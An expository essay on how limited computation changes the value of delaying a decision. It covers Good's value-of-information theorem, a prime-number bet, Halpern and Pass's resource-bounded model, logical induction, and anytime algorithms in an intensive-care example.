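# How limited computation changes the value of delaying a decision

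## Why timing makes no difference when computation is free

Decision theory is the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. It ranks options by their expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Textbooks explain in detail what to choose but mostly ignore when to choose it. They can ignore timing because they describe an ideal agent that computes everything instantly, without using any resources, and so already knows every consequence of its beliefs. People, firms and computer programs are resource-bounded agents, whose reasoning takes time, memory or money. Whether they settle a question today or next week can matter a good deal, even if nothing happens in the meantime except thinking.

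The value of delay is the expected utility of deciding later, counting any losses from waiting, minus the expected utility of deciding now. Starting with the case where this value is zero makes the effect of limited computation easier to see.

### Actions and policies

"Deciding now" can mean committing to an action or committing to a policy. An agent commits to an action when it fixes what it will do, whatever it learns later. It commits to a policy when it fixes a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent may learn. For example, "take the umbrella tomorrow" is an action, and "take the umbrella tomorrow if the sky is grey at eight" is a policy.

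Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, treats the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. In his example, someone has to decide whether to break a sixth egg, possibly rotten, into a bowl that already holds five good ones. If the egg ruins the omelette, they also have to decide what to do about breakfast. Savage includes that decision in the original choice by describing the acts more fully: break the egg and in case of disaster have toast, or break the egg and in case of disaster take the family to a restaurant. Someone who chooses from the full list has provided for every contingency, and "there is nothing for him to wait for".

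For example, an agent is offered a bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and loses 60 if it lands tails. The agent will see how the coin lands before the bet closes, and can choose in advance among four rules for whether to bet.

| Rule | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept in any case | +100 | −60 | 20 |
| Accept if heads, decline if tails | +100 | 0 | 50 |
| Decline if heads, accept if tails | 0 | −60 | −30 |
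| Decline in any case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that makes no plan, looks at the coin and then chooses the best action will accept on heads and decline on tails, which is also worth 50. Waiting is therefore worth 30 more than accepting early, but the same as choosing the policy "accept if heads" early.

### The equivalence of early and late choice

The tie in the last comparison holds generally. In *Modeling Knowledge*, a chapter of his book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) distinguishes ex-ante from ex-post decisions. An agent makes an ex-ante decision before the information arrives, choosing what to do for each thing it might learn, and makes an ex-post decision once it has the information. Rubinstein observes that the distinction makes no difference for fully rational agents in standard problems.

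The proof is a regrouping of terms. Let ω stand for a state of the world, π(ω) for its probability and u(a, ω) for the utility of action a in that state. The information sorts the states into non-overlapping cells: on learning that it is in cell E, the agent knows that one of the states in E obtains and no more. A policy names one action a(E) for each cell. Its expected utility, summed over all states, is

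Σ_E π(E) · [ Σ_{ω in E} π(ω | E) · u(a(E), ω) ]

A planner maximises the whole sum, while an agent that waits and finds itself in cell E maximises only the bracket for E. Each bracket contains a single action, and changing that action doesn't affect the other brackets, so the sum is largest exactly when every bracket is. The planner and the agent that waits therefore choose the same actions, or equally good ones if there are ties.

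The planner has to solve the choice problem for every cell, whereas an agent that waits solves it only for the cell that comes up. With a million possible signals, the planner solves a million problems instead of one. The proof leaves out this extra work, which makes no difference to an ideal agent because its computation is free.

### Free information never hurts

The gap of 30 between waiting and early acceptance is also an instance of a general result. If an agent can make a free observation before it acts, its expected utility is at least as high as if it acted without looking. The best-known proof is I. J. Good's, from 1967. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* and Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* both go through it line by line.

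Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the possible results of the observation. An agent that acts now must pick one act for all of them, so the best it can get is

max_a Σ_k Pr(e_k) · EU(a | e_k)

An agent that looks first can pick a different act after each result, and expects

Σ_k Pr(e_k) · max_a EU(a | e_k)

The upper line is the maximum of an average, and the lower line is the average of the maxima. The upper line can never exceed the lower, because the act that does best on average is still available after each result. For the coin, accepting averages 20 and declining averages 0, so the maximum of the averages is 20. The maxima are 100 after heads and 0 after tails, which average 50. The difference, here 30, is the value of information, the expected gain from learning a fact before choosing.

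The result predates its usual name. Ramsey proved a version of it in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a manuscript note he wrote in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. Savage also proved a form of it.

A graph drawn by Ramsey is still the quickest way to see how much a piece of evidence is worth. It plots the expected utility of the best available act against a probability, here the probability p of heads. For the coin bet, the curve is flat at zero up to p = 0.375, above which accepting has positive expected utility, and then rises in a straight line to 100 at p = 1. At p = 0.5 its height is 20. Seeing the coin moves p to 0 or 1 with equal chances, and the average height at those two points is 50. Because the curve never bends downwards, spreading p out in this way cannot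 lower the average height.

The same picture covers evidence that leaves the agent uncertain. Suppose the agent gets only a glimpse of the coin, after which p will be 0.8 or 0.2. The heights there are 68 and 0, which average 34. The agent had 20 before, so the glimpse is worth 14. A blurrier glimpse that leaves p at 0.6 or 0.4 gives heights of 36 and 4, which average 20. This glimpse is worth nothing because the agent would accept the bet either way, and information has value only if it might change a choice.

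Together, the two results show that choosing after an observation can be better than choosing an action early, but no better than choosing the best policy early, because that policy already captures the full value of the information.

### Option value

Accepting the bet early is worse than waiting because the agent can't take it back when tails comes up. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open its option value. It arises wherever an action is costly to undo, and the standard application is investment. According to the summary of that literature in *Thinking Ahead* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2005), a rational investor may put off a project with a positive expected return to avoid being stuck with it if it loses money. Likewise, accepting the coin bet now is worth 20, which is better than nothing, but it is still a mistake if waiting is free. If waiting costs c, the agent should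 wait as long as c is below 30. If the agent could accept now and cancel for free on seeing tails, accepting early would also be worth 50, so waiting would have no option value.

Option value depends on when an agent acts, not on when it decides. An investor who decides in January to build in June if demand has passed a certain level keeps the whole option value, because nothing has been built yet. An ideal agent can choose the two dates separately, so the real-options literature gives it a reason to delay acting but not to delay deciding.

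### What the equivalence depends on

Timing is neutral under five conditions:

- Computation is free.
- The policy can depend on every signal the agent may receive.
- Waiting costs nothing.
- The agent updates its beliefs coherently, and acts on them.
- Nobody predicts the policy or reacts to it.

Each of the decision problems that follow drops at least one of them. The conditions are not pedantry, since quite ordinary situations break them.

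The requirement about signals can fail when memory is limited. Rubinstein describes a decision maker who learns something early that would be useful later, but who will have forgotten it by then. A plan made at the outset can't make the later move depend on the forgotten fact. The decision maker does better to leave the later move open and choose it after learning the fact and before forgetting it. Delay therefore has a positive value even compared with the best early policy, and all of that value comes from the limit on memory.

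The drawbacks of waiting and looking can be easy to miss. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. In a subtler case from Schwarz, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography but would prefer the biography after finding out who the murderer is. The reader sensibly declines a free plot summary, because knowing the murderer's name would itself spoil the novel. According to Wheeler, Bayesian lore holds that all such exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. That seems a fair description of the novel, where the reader would lose the suspense, but a more strained one of Schwarz's other cases, in which someone has predicted what the agent would do.

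Coherent updating fails in Rubinstein's example of a seller and a buyer. There are three equally likely states, A, B and C. The seller offers a bet that pays the buyer 3 in state B and costs him 2 in A or C. The average payoff is −1/3, so the buyer would refuse. The seller then promises free, truthful information: in state A he will reveal that C has not occurred, and in state C that A has not. In state B the buyer will know that he is in B. A buyer who ignores how the seller picks the hints hears "not C", splits his belief evenly between A and B, expects to gain 0.5 and accepts. He reasons the same way on hearing "not A", so he accepts in every state and loses 1/3 on average. He would have lost nothing by refusing outright, and the policy "accept only if certain of B" would have earned him 1, which is 4/3 more than he gets by waiting for the information and then reacting to it.

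Skyrms reduces the requirement on updating to the condition that the agent trusts its later self. On the supposition that its probability for a claim will be x after learning, its probability for that claim now must also be x. He shows that if this condition holds, the theorem on free information survives almost any kind of learning, whether or not the agent could put into words what it learnt. Ulysses violates the condition. He expects the sirens' song to stop him believing that the rocks are dangerous, gives that future opinion no credit, and arranges beforehand that he will be unable to act on it. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that the theorem also does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing rules for how such agents choose.

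London and Mohseni (2025) note in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that the guarantee breaks down in games, where one player's act can change the probabilities of the states that matter to that player. Rubinstein explains how ignorance can protect a player. If player 1 lacks a certain piece of information, player 2 may be sure that player 1 will not take some action, and so doesn't need to make a preventive move that would hurt player 1. Getting that information, even for free, would remove the protection.

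### Logical omniscience

An agent with free computation is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows. Standard models of knowledge implicitly assume this. In the logician Saul Kripke's model, which Rubinstein presents, an agent knows a sentence when the sentence is true in every state the agent has not ruled out. A logical truth holds in every state, so the agent knows it whether the proof takes one line or ten thousand pages. Rubinstein points out that the model cannot make knowledge depend on how complicated a proposition is.

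Savage encountered the same issue when he listed objects that a person might be uncertain about, including eggs, the temperature in Chicago and the decimal expansion of π. He called the last example a little anomalous, because whatever a person does not know about π "he could know in principle by thinking sufficiently hard about it". An ideal agent has already done the thinking. In terms of the proof above, a calculation is an observation with only one possible result, to which this agent already gives probability 1. The average of the maxima then has a single term and equals the maximum of the average, so the calculation has zero value. Skyrms makes the same point about deliberation in general, which can yield information only if the agent is at first uncertain where it will lead.

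Savage did not think anyone could live up to this. Taken to its limit, his approach would have a person survey every policy for the rest of his life and pick one today. He called this ridiculous, since people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He proposed applying the theory to "small worlds", problems simplified until a person can plan for every contingency in advance. Binmore, in *Making Decisions in Large Worlds*, takes this restriction seriously and argues that rational choice in general needs more than Bayesian theory, because in a large world nobody can plan for some contingencies until they arise. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud also start from the everyday fact that people think through the decisions that seem most important and leave the rest until they come up. No model in which thinking is free can explain why people do this.

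Delay can therefore be valuable for three reasons. First, the agent may observe new facts about the world, although an early policy can capture all of their value. Second, other agents react to what they believe the agent has decided or will decide, which can make committing early better or worse than committing late. Third, delay gives the agent time to calculate, which adds no information from outside. An early policy can depend on a calculation that nobody has run yet ("accept if the number turns out to be prime"), but someone still has to find the time to run it, and someone had to think enough to see that this was the rule to adopt.

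## A bet on a prime number: how calculation yields information

Someone shows an agent a whole number and asks whether it is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself). The agent wins $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) uses this bet to show how decision theory changes when computation counts against the agent's payoff.

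The agent needs no more facts about the outside world to settle the bet. Arithmetic alone shows that 1,000,001, which looks as if it might be prime, is 101 times 9,901. An ideal agent knows this immediately and collects $1,000. A person without a computer has to work it out, and may reasonably wonder whether the prize is worth the effort.

### What the calculation is worth

Suppose the agent starts with a credence (a subjective probability) of one half that the number is prime. Either answer has an expected value of $0, so without calculation the best choice is to pass and take the $1. Now give the agent a test that is right 90% of the time. Following the test has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $800, which is $799 more than passing. The value of computation is this $799 minus the value of the time and effort the test takes. An agent that commits to passing before it runs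 the test gives this up.

One half is an odd starting point, though, because only about 1 in 27 of the whole numbers below 2^40 (roughly 1.1 trillion) is prime. If the agent knows that the number was drawn at random from that range, it can answer "not prime" without examining the number and expect about $925. The 90% test is now worth nothing, because the agent should answer "not prime" whatever the test outputs. Even when the output is "prime", the number is composite (not prime) about three times in four, since composites are so common that false "prime" results outnumber correct ones. If the agent followed the test, it would expect only $800.

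A real test behaves in much the same way. There are 25 primes below 100, and dividing by all of them takes a few minutes by hand. If any of them divides the number, it is composite, and about 91% of the composites below 2^40 have a factor that small. If the number is equally likely to be prime or composite, an agent that answers "not prime" when it finds a factor and "prime" when it doesn't will be right about 96% of the time and has an expected payoff of about $914. For a random number, failing to find a factor raises the credence in "prime" only from 4% to 31%, so the answer stays "not prime". The agent would have to try about 280 primes, up to about 1,800, without finding a factor before "prime" became the better answer.

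| | Primes and composites equally likely | Number drawn at random below 2^40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without calculating | 1 (pass) | 925 ("not prime") |
| Gain from dividing by the 25 primes below 100 | 913 | 0 |
| Gain from a test that is right 90% of the time | 799 | 0 |
| Gain from a test that is right 99% of the time | 979 | 55 |
| Gain from a perfect test | 999 | 75 |

The gains are in dollars, before subtracting the cost of the calculation. The same few minutes of division earn the agent over $900 in one column and nothing in the other, so the value of a calculation depends on what the agent believed beforehand.

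Halpern and colleagues expect many people to pass on all but simple inputs. This is a sensible guess about people, but it doesn't follow from the payoffs. An agent that maximises expected dollars and has decided not to calculate should pass only if its credence that the number is prime lies within 0.0005 of one half. Otherwise, guessing the likelier answer has a higher expected payoff. People who pass on a 13-digit number presumably dislike the risk of losing $1,000, or have never thought about how rare primes are.

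### The formal model

The model behind the example comes from Halpern and Pass's *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011). In an ordinary decision problem the agent chooses an action. Here it chooses an algorithm, and the algorithm produces the action. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, represents each algorithm. The problem has eight parts:

- S is the set of states of nature, which cover everything the agent is uncertain about.
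- T is the set of types. A type is the information the agent starts with, here the number itself.
- A is the set of actions: "prime", "not prime" and "pass".
- Pr gives a probability to each combination of a state and a type.
- 𝓜 is the set of algorithms from which the agent can choose.
- C is the complexity function. C(M, s, t) measures how costly it is to run algorithm M on input t in state s. It can stand for running time, memory, the size of the program or the difficulty of thinking of it.
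- O is the output function. O(M, s, t) is the action that M produces on input t in state s.
- u is the utility, which depends on the state, the type, the action and the complexity.

The agent picks the algorithm with the highest expected utility:

EU(M) = Σ_{s,t} Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

For the prime bet, Halpern and Pass reduce the payoffs to 10 for a correct answer and 1 for passing. From the payoff they subtract the algorithm's complexity, which is 0 if it finishes within 2^20 steps (about a million) and 10 if it takes longer. A correct answer that arrives late is therefore worth 0, less than passing on time, so a quick method that is usually right can beat a slow one that is always right. Halpern and Pass quote I. J. Good, who wrote in 1952 that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred".

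### States that contradict mathematics

It is odd that C and O depend on the state of nature, because a program's running time and output on a given input are mathematical facts, which cannot vary with the state of the world. Whether 1,000,001 is prime is also a mathematical fact.

The number 1,000,001 is composite in every state that respects mathematics, so an agent that considered only such states would be logically omniscient. To represent an agent that is unsure, the model deliberately includes states in which 1,000,001 is prime, and others in which a program that really runs for ever stops after a thousand steps. Philosophers call these impossible worlds. Running a calculation then works like making an observation, because the agent sees the output and discards the states in which the output would have been different.

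A drawback of this solution is that the probabilities no longer have to be logically consistent. An agent may give a credence of one half to "1,000,001 is prime" and also one half to "101 × 9,901 = 1,000,001", as if the two claims were unrelated. The model takes such credences as given and provides no way to criticise them.

One way to avoid impossible states is to have the agent choose its algorithm before it sees the number, so that it has ordinary uncertainty about which number will come up. But it then needs one algorithm that does well on all inputs, and there may be no fast one. Once the agent has seen the number, a fast and perfect algorithm certainly exists, because one of the two programs that print a fixed answer and stop must be right, though the agent doesn't know which. Halpern and Pass point out that the order of choice matters only if complexity counts, and then has a major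 effect. So when complexity counts, early and late choice are not equivalent, even for a single agent to whom nobody reacts. If the agent fixes its method in January for a number that arrives in June, it must accept the computation required by a method that can handle any number. If it waits, it may find that the number ends in 4 and so isn't prime.

### When thinking is informative

Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the possible results of a calculation, and c its cost. By the same reasoning as for observations, the value of running the calculation before choosing is

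Σ_k Pr(r_k) · max_a EU(a | r_k) − max_a EU(a) − c

This is positive only under certain conditions, and each of them can fail in the prime bet.

If the agent is already certain of the result, the calculation gives it no information and still costs c. Halpern and Pass mention a program that stops after one step and outputs "not prime" whatever the input. An agent may be unsure whether that output is correct, but it knows what the output will be, so it learns nothing by running the program.

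At least one possible result must also change what the agent does. The 90% test does not meet this condition when the number is random. But what the agent does includes what it calculates next. Looking at the last digit of a random number never changes the agent's answer to the bet, because even a number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 is prime only about 9% of the time. Suppose, though, that the agent can buy a perfect test for $50. Using it on every number gains an average of $75 − $50 = $25. Using it only on the 40% of numbers with those endings raises the average gain to about $55. Looking at the last digit first is therefore worth about $30, because it saves the agent from buying pointless tests.

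A calculation can improve a choice only if the choice is still open when the result arrives. To show by division that a number just below 2^40 is prime, a person has to try all 82,025 primes below 2^20. At ten seconds each, that takes nine and a half days without sleep, which is too long if the answer is due within a week. Even a one-minute calculation can't help an agent that has already irrevocably answered "prime". But an agent can commit in advance to giving whichever answer the division supports and still benefit, provided that the division ends in time.

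The gain from a calculation has to exceed its cost. A perfect test on a random number brings $75, so it isn't worth an afternoon that the agent values at $100. Halpern and Pass explain some well-known human habits this way. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that older Harvard professors who already had a health plan took up a new option much less often than new professors did. Someone with an acceptable plan can rationally decide that comparing the alternatives isn't worth the trouble. Samuelson and Zeckhauser offered this as one of several explanations, and the behaviour alone doesn't show that it is the right one.

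The same reasoning applies to evidence that an agent has but hasn't yet read. Suppose it must guess which of two equally likely possibilities is true, for a prize of 1. It has a stack of reports, each of which is right with probability 0.7, and reading each one reduces its payoff by 0.02. Reading seven reports instead of five raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.837 to 0.874. This gain of 0.037 is less than the 0.04 lost by reading two more reports, so the agent does better to stop at five. Because such agents leave later evidence unread, early evidence strongly influences their conclusions. Halpern and Pass show that two such agents with slightly different starting beliefs can receive the same sequence of evidence and reach opposite conclusions, because one of them is convinced early and stops reading.

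Finally, the agent's credences about its own calculations must be trustworthy. The formula uses the agent's opinion of how reliable its methods are. If it believes that its mental arithmetic is right 90% of the time and the true figure is 40%, it expects 800 but averages −200. Passing would have earned it 1. Bias is a problem even if the agent knows about it. Someone who always ends up convinced that a number is prime after an hour of failing to factor it can predict the conclusion before starting. Such a person violates Skyrms's condition of trust in one's later self, and shouldn't simply adopt whatever opinion they hold after the hour.

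### A safe with a forty-digit combination

Computation also changes the value of ordinary information. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning that number is worth $1,000,000. The safe's combination is a 40-digit binary number. How much should an agent pay to learn the first 20 digits?

If the agent has time to try 2^20 combinations, learning the first 20 digits is worth a million dollars less about 95 cents. Without the digits, it faces 2^40 combinations, so its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million and its prospects are worth about 95 cents. With them, only 2^20 combinations remain, and it can try them all. The obvious calculation values the digits at zero because the agent gives each possible secret a probability of 0.001 both before and after learning them.

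Halpern and Pass define the value of computational information so as to capture this. Let q be what the agent learns:

E[ sup_M EU(M | q) ] − sup_M EU(M)

This is the usual value of information with algorithms in place of actions. "Sup", the least upper bound, replaces the maximum because infinitely many algorithms may include no best one. The digits don't change the agent's beliefs about the secret, but they change which search is best. In the formula, the agent picks its algorithm after learning q. An agent that had to pick before learning q would need one algorithm that could use every possible hint, and the "sup" in the first term would move outside the average. This hardly matters for the safe, since "try everything that begins with these digits" is a short program.

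The safe is a slightly misleading illustration of thought, because its combination is a fact about the world that thinking alone cannot reveal. But the example does show that a hint can be valuable just because it shortens a search. The hint would be worthless to an agent that could try all 2^40 combinations without time or effort.

Limited computation can also destroy the value of information. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent wins 100 if it correctly guesses a number between 1 and 100, so a blind guess wins 1 on average. An informant sends the agent the product of two large primes and will reveal the winning number if the agent sends back the two factors. This conversation is worth 99 to an ideal agent and roughly nothing to one for which factoring takes too much computation.

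The formula can also measure the value of advice about methods. Halpern and Pass consider the value of learning about an algorithm that always determines in time whether the number is prime. For a random number the value is close to 0, because answering "not prime" without calculating already earns nearly the full 10. When the number is equally likely to be prime or composite, they put the value close to 9, because the agent's own methods are unlikely to earn much more than 1. That seems too pessimistic about those methods for typical composites. If a wrong answer loses 10, in line with the dollar version, the 25 divisions already earn about 9.1, so the advice adds less than 1. Their figure is right if whoever sets the question picks composites that have only large factors.

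### Credences that move without evidence

Standard probability theory can't guide an agent's credence in an arithmetical claim, or how that credence should change as the agent thinks. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using the claim φ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, in the logician's sense that the first is never true without the second. The laws of probability require that a claim be at least as probable as anything that implies it. So if φ is true, a perfectly coherent agent must be as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

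The usual defence of these laws is the Dutch book argument, which shows that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker can run a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't know a theorem that the bookmaker knows. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard in 1967. As Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, an agent has to obey the law about implication only once it has proved the implication. An agent may therefore hold a credence of one half in "1,000,001 is prime" until it finds the factor 101. Hacking's standard doesn't specify which credence to hold until then, so it also allows 0.99 or 0.04.

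I. J. Good used the term dynamic probability for a probability that changes through thinking alone. In chess, the position on the board already determines the result under perfect play, yet a player's probability of winning goes up and down as he looks further ahead. Good developed the idea in a 1977 essay on computer chess, which he later reprinted in *Good Thinking*. The concept allows for such changes but doesn't specify how large they should be.

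Logical induction does supply a standard. Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices in a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's credence on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slow process publishes theorems, for instance all those with a proof of at most n characters on day n. The traders are computer programs that take the prices as input and place orders. A trader's running time may grow with n, but no faster than some polynomial in n.

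Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents for ever and a trader bought one share a day. Once the proof came out, each further share would cost 50 cents and pay a dollar, so the trader's winnings would grow without limit although it had only ever risked a fixed sum. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound, across all valuations of its shares that are consistent with the theorems published so far. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. In effect, it protects the agent against any bookmaker who can compute his bets efficiently, but not against one who happens to know a hard theorem.

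It isn't obvious that any prices meet the criterion, because the prices must be set to allow for orders that depend on them. For example, a sentence could be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 or above will then trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require that orders vary continuously with prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that, for any single trader, there are prices at which it can't profit, however the facts turn out.

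The algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into one. It lists them, gives each a budget, and scales down the orders of those further down the list so that the infinite sum is finite. The combined trader exploits the market if any single trader does. On day n, the algorithm searches by brute force for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars. Its total gain over all days is then at most one dollar, so it never exploits the market, which means no single trader does either.

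Several kinds of good reasoning follow from the criterion:

- Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, though nobody can prove this in general. The price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches a dollar by day n, perhaps ages before the program finishes running on that input. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying the shares cheaply.
- For digits of π that no trader can work out in time, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.
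- Today's price of a claim approaches the agent's own expectation of its later price. This is the counterpart, for thinking, of trust in one's later self. It has sensible exceptions for paradoxical sentences about the agent's own future prices.

The last of these matters most for the value of delay, because it shows that a computable agent can meet the condition of trustworthy credences, at least eventually. That restriction is serious, since the guarantees hold in the limit and the known bounds on how soon they take effect are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that one can change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. It could give the wrong answer about every number n below 2^40 on day n and still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion gives no assurance to an agent whose bet settles on Friday.

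The algorithm also assigns probabilities to all sentences in its own order, whether or not a decision depends on them, whereas Savage asked in 1967 for a theory of probability that takes account of the effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". For the prime bet, the density of primes and a few minutes of division are far more useful.

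### Thinking about what one wants

Deliberation can also change how an agent values its options. London and Mohseni model this with a story about an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. Each sees two options, sharing the orange or fighting for all of it, and is indifferent between them. On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the fruit for its seeds, and the baker that he wants the rind for his pastries. "Sharing" turns out to cover two different acts, one of which gives both of them what they want.

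In the model, an agent thinks about an act by splitting it into finer versions. It doesn't know in advance how much it will value each version, but it assigns probabilities to the possible values. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions. First, the agent's present valuation of the act must equal the valuation it expects to have after thinking. Second, the agent must be uncertain about the outcome, in a sense that gives exact ties between versions zero probability. London and Mohseni prove that splitting the best available act then has strictly positive expected value.

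Suppose sharing is worth 10 to the arborist. She expects one version to be worth 14 and the other 6, but doesn't know which is which. The average is still 10, but thinking lets her identify and insist on the version worth 14, so the thinking is worth 4. If each round of thinking takes the same effort and the gains shrink towards zero, she should continue until the next gain is worth less than the effort. If the gains are 4, 2, 1 and so on, and each round takes effort worth 1.5, she thinks twice and comes out 3 ahead.

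The theorem on free information guarantees only that looking does no harm, while London and Mohseni promise a definite gain because they assume that the versions of an act differ in value. One of two unequal versions is always better than their average, so thinking will reveal something better than the original act, provided the agent can choose between the versions. If the arborist cannot choose who gets the rind, she still faces the average and gains nothing.

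Splitting an act can sometimes remove a conflict between values. An agent torn between honesty and compassion may find a version of one option that is better on both counts, so it doesn't need to decide how to trade honesty off against compassion. London and Mohseni show only that this can happen with positive probability.

It is debatable whether all this is really about values. Arguably, the arborist wanted seeds all along and discovered a new way of dividing an orange. London and Mohseni reply that refining values has benefits beyond those of learning facts, and they use games to show this. Extra information can hurt a player in a game, but they prove that if one player in a simple zero-sum game (where one side's gain is the other's loss) splits an act, both players' expected payoffs rise. The proof covers only the equilibrium with the highest total welfare, and it assumes that the two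 players' valuations shift independently of each other. Much of the result depends on the second assumption, because payoffs that shift independently will almost never keep adding up to zero. If the shifts always mirror each other, as they do in chess and poker, the game stays zero-sum and the result no longer holds.

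## A doctor with a deteriorating patient: how long to compute before acting

A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing. If she has only mild respiratory distress, a mechanical ventilator could harm her, because she might be hard to wean off it, spend a long time in hospital and die of pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and doesn't get a ventilator soon, her heart may stop. A computer can calculate the probability of respiratory failure from her symptoms, but her condition may worsen during the calculation.

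*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) uses this patient to study how long an agent with limited resources should compute before it acts. In the prime bet, a calculation had a fixed cost and the agent only had to decide whether to run it. Here the harm from delay grows with every second, and the agent can stop at any point and act on what it has worked out so far.

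### Answers that improve with time

Many algorithms output nothing until they finish, which makes them risky when time is short. An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment with a usable answer, and the answer gets better the longer it runs. The term comes from the computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, who developed the idea in the 1980s. Horvitz worked on essentially the same idea, which he called "flexible computation". Boddy's *Anytime Problem Solving Using Dynamic Programming* (1991) applies it to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. A simple anytime method for this problem starts with any route and keeps looking for shorter ones, so it can return the best route found so far whenever it is stopped.

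To decide how long to run such an algorithm, an agent needs to know how quickly the answers tend to improve. Dean and Boddy used the term "performance profile" for a model that gives the expected quality of the answer for each amount of computing time. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) uses a more detailed version, a table with the probability of each quality level after each amount of time. Engineers fill in the table by running the algorithm on many problems and recording the quality of its answers over time.

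The agent also needs to know what an answer of a given quality is worth at a given time. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, separates two parts of this time-dependent utility. The first is what the best action found so far would be worth if the agent could take it without delay. The second is what the patient loses by waiting. In the simplest case, the net value is the first minus the second.

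### The halting time

Let V(t) be the value of the answer after t minutes of computing and C(t) the cost of a delay of t minutes. The agent wants the t with the highest V(t) − C(t). If this halting time is later than zero and both curves are smooth, then at that moment

V′(t) = C′(t)

The left side is how much another moment of computing improves the answer, and the right side is how much is lost by waiting that moment. The improvement is larger than the loss until the halting time, after which the loss is larger.

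*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) states when an agent can rely on this condition. If V is concave, so that each further minute of computing adds less than the one before, and C is convex, so that each further minute of waiting does at least as much harm as the one before, the net value has only one peak. An agent that finds a point where the gain from computing a moment longer equals the harm from waiting that moment has therefore found the best time to stop. If even the first moment of computing gains no more than the harm from waiting, the agent should act at once.

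For example, suppose the treatment a doctor would choose without computing is worth 60, and the treatment she would choose after a complete calculation is worth 100. After t minutes, the value of the answer is 100 − 40e^(−kt). The number k measures computing speed. At k = 0.5, each minute removes about 39% of the remaining shortfall. Waiting costs 5 a minute, so the net value is

N(t) = 100 − 40e^(−kt) − 5t

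Its slope is 40k·e^(−kt) − 5. Setting this to zero gives e^(kt) = 8k, and taking logarithms gives the halting time:

t* = ln(8k) / k

The formula applies if k is above 1/8. If k is 1/8 or less, the doctor should not compute at all, because even at the start computing adds only 40k a minute, which is no more than the 5 a minute that delay loses. Horvitz and Breese derive the same result for a calculation whose total gain is 1. Their halting time is −ln(c/k)/k, where c is the rate of loss from delay. Here the total gain is 40, so c is 5/40, or 1/8.

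| Speed k | Best delay (minutes) | Net value | Gain over acting without computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 or less | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.35 | 63.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.34 | 2.94 | 70.6 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 76.1 | 16.1 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 84.6 | 24.6 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 97.3 | 37.3 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 99.6 | 39.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 40 |

Computing for too long can be worse than not computing at all. At k = 0.5, the net value falls back to 60 after about 7.8 minutes. Beyond that point, the doctor has an almost perfect answer, but the patient would have done better if she had acted on her first guess.

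The best delay also depends on how urgent the case is. If each minute of waiting reduces the value by 10 instead of 5, the best delay at k = 0.5 falls from 2.77 minutes to 1.39, and the net value from 76.1 to 66.1. If each minute reduces it by 20 or more, the doctor should act at once. The effect is larger in an example from Horvitz and Breese, where doubling the loss per second cuts the best computing time from 9.16 seconds to 2.23, and the net value from 0.23 to 0.02, on a scale where a perfect answer without delay is worth 1.

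### Slow and fast reasoners

The best delay is zero at both ends of the table. A very slow reasoner acts at once because computing improves the answer by less than the patient loses in the meantime, and an unlimited reasoner does so because it already has the perfect answer. Between these extremes, the best delay rises with the reasoner's speed, k, to a maximum of 2.94 minutes at k = e/8, or about 0.34, and then falls.

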